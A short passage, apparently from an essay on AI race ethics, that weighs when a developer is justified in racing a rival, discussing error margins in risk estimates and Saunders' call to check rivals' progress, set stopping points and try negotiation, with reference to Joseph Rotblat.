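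The margin should therefore depend on how wrong D's estimates could be. In this last case, D would make people less safe only if it had overestimated R's risk more than eightfold. In the original example, D expects to reduce R's risk by 8 points and add 6 of its own, so it would do harm if the true reduction were 5. Nobody can predict a rival's behaviour that accurately, and an expected net benefit of 2 points is far from overwhelming evidence.

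Saunders also accepts that a developer should weigh the danger of a rival's winning against the danger of racing. But he thinks it should check how close the rival is, write down when it would stop, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation, even if they seem unlikely to work. He admires Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who resigned from the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Hitler would not get the bomb. In Johnson's example, Janik has no other way to reach the detonator, whereas a developer that has never tried to negotiate with its rivals doesn't know whether it has an alternative to racing.
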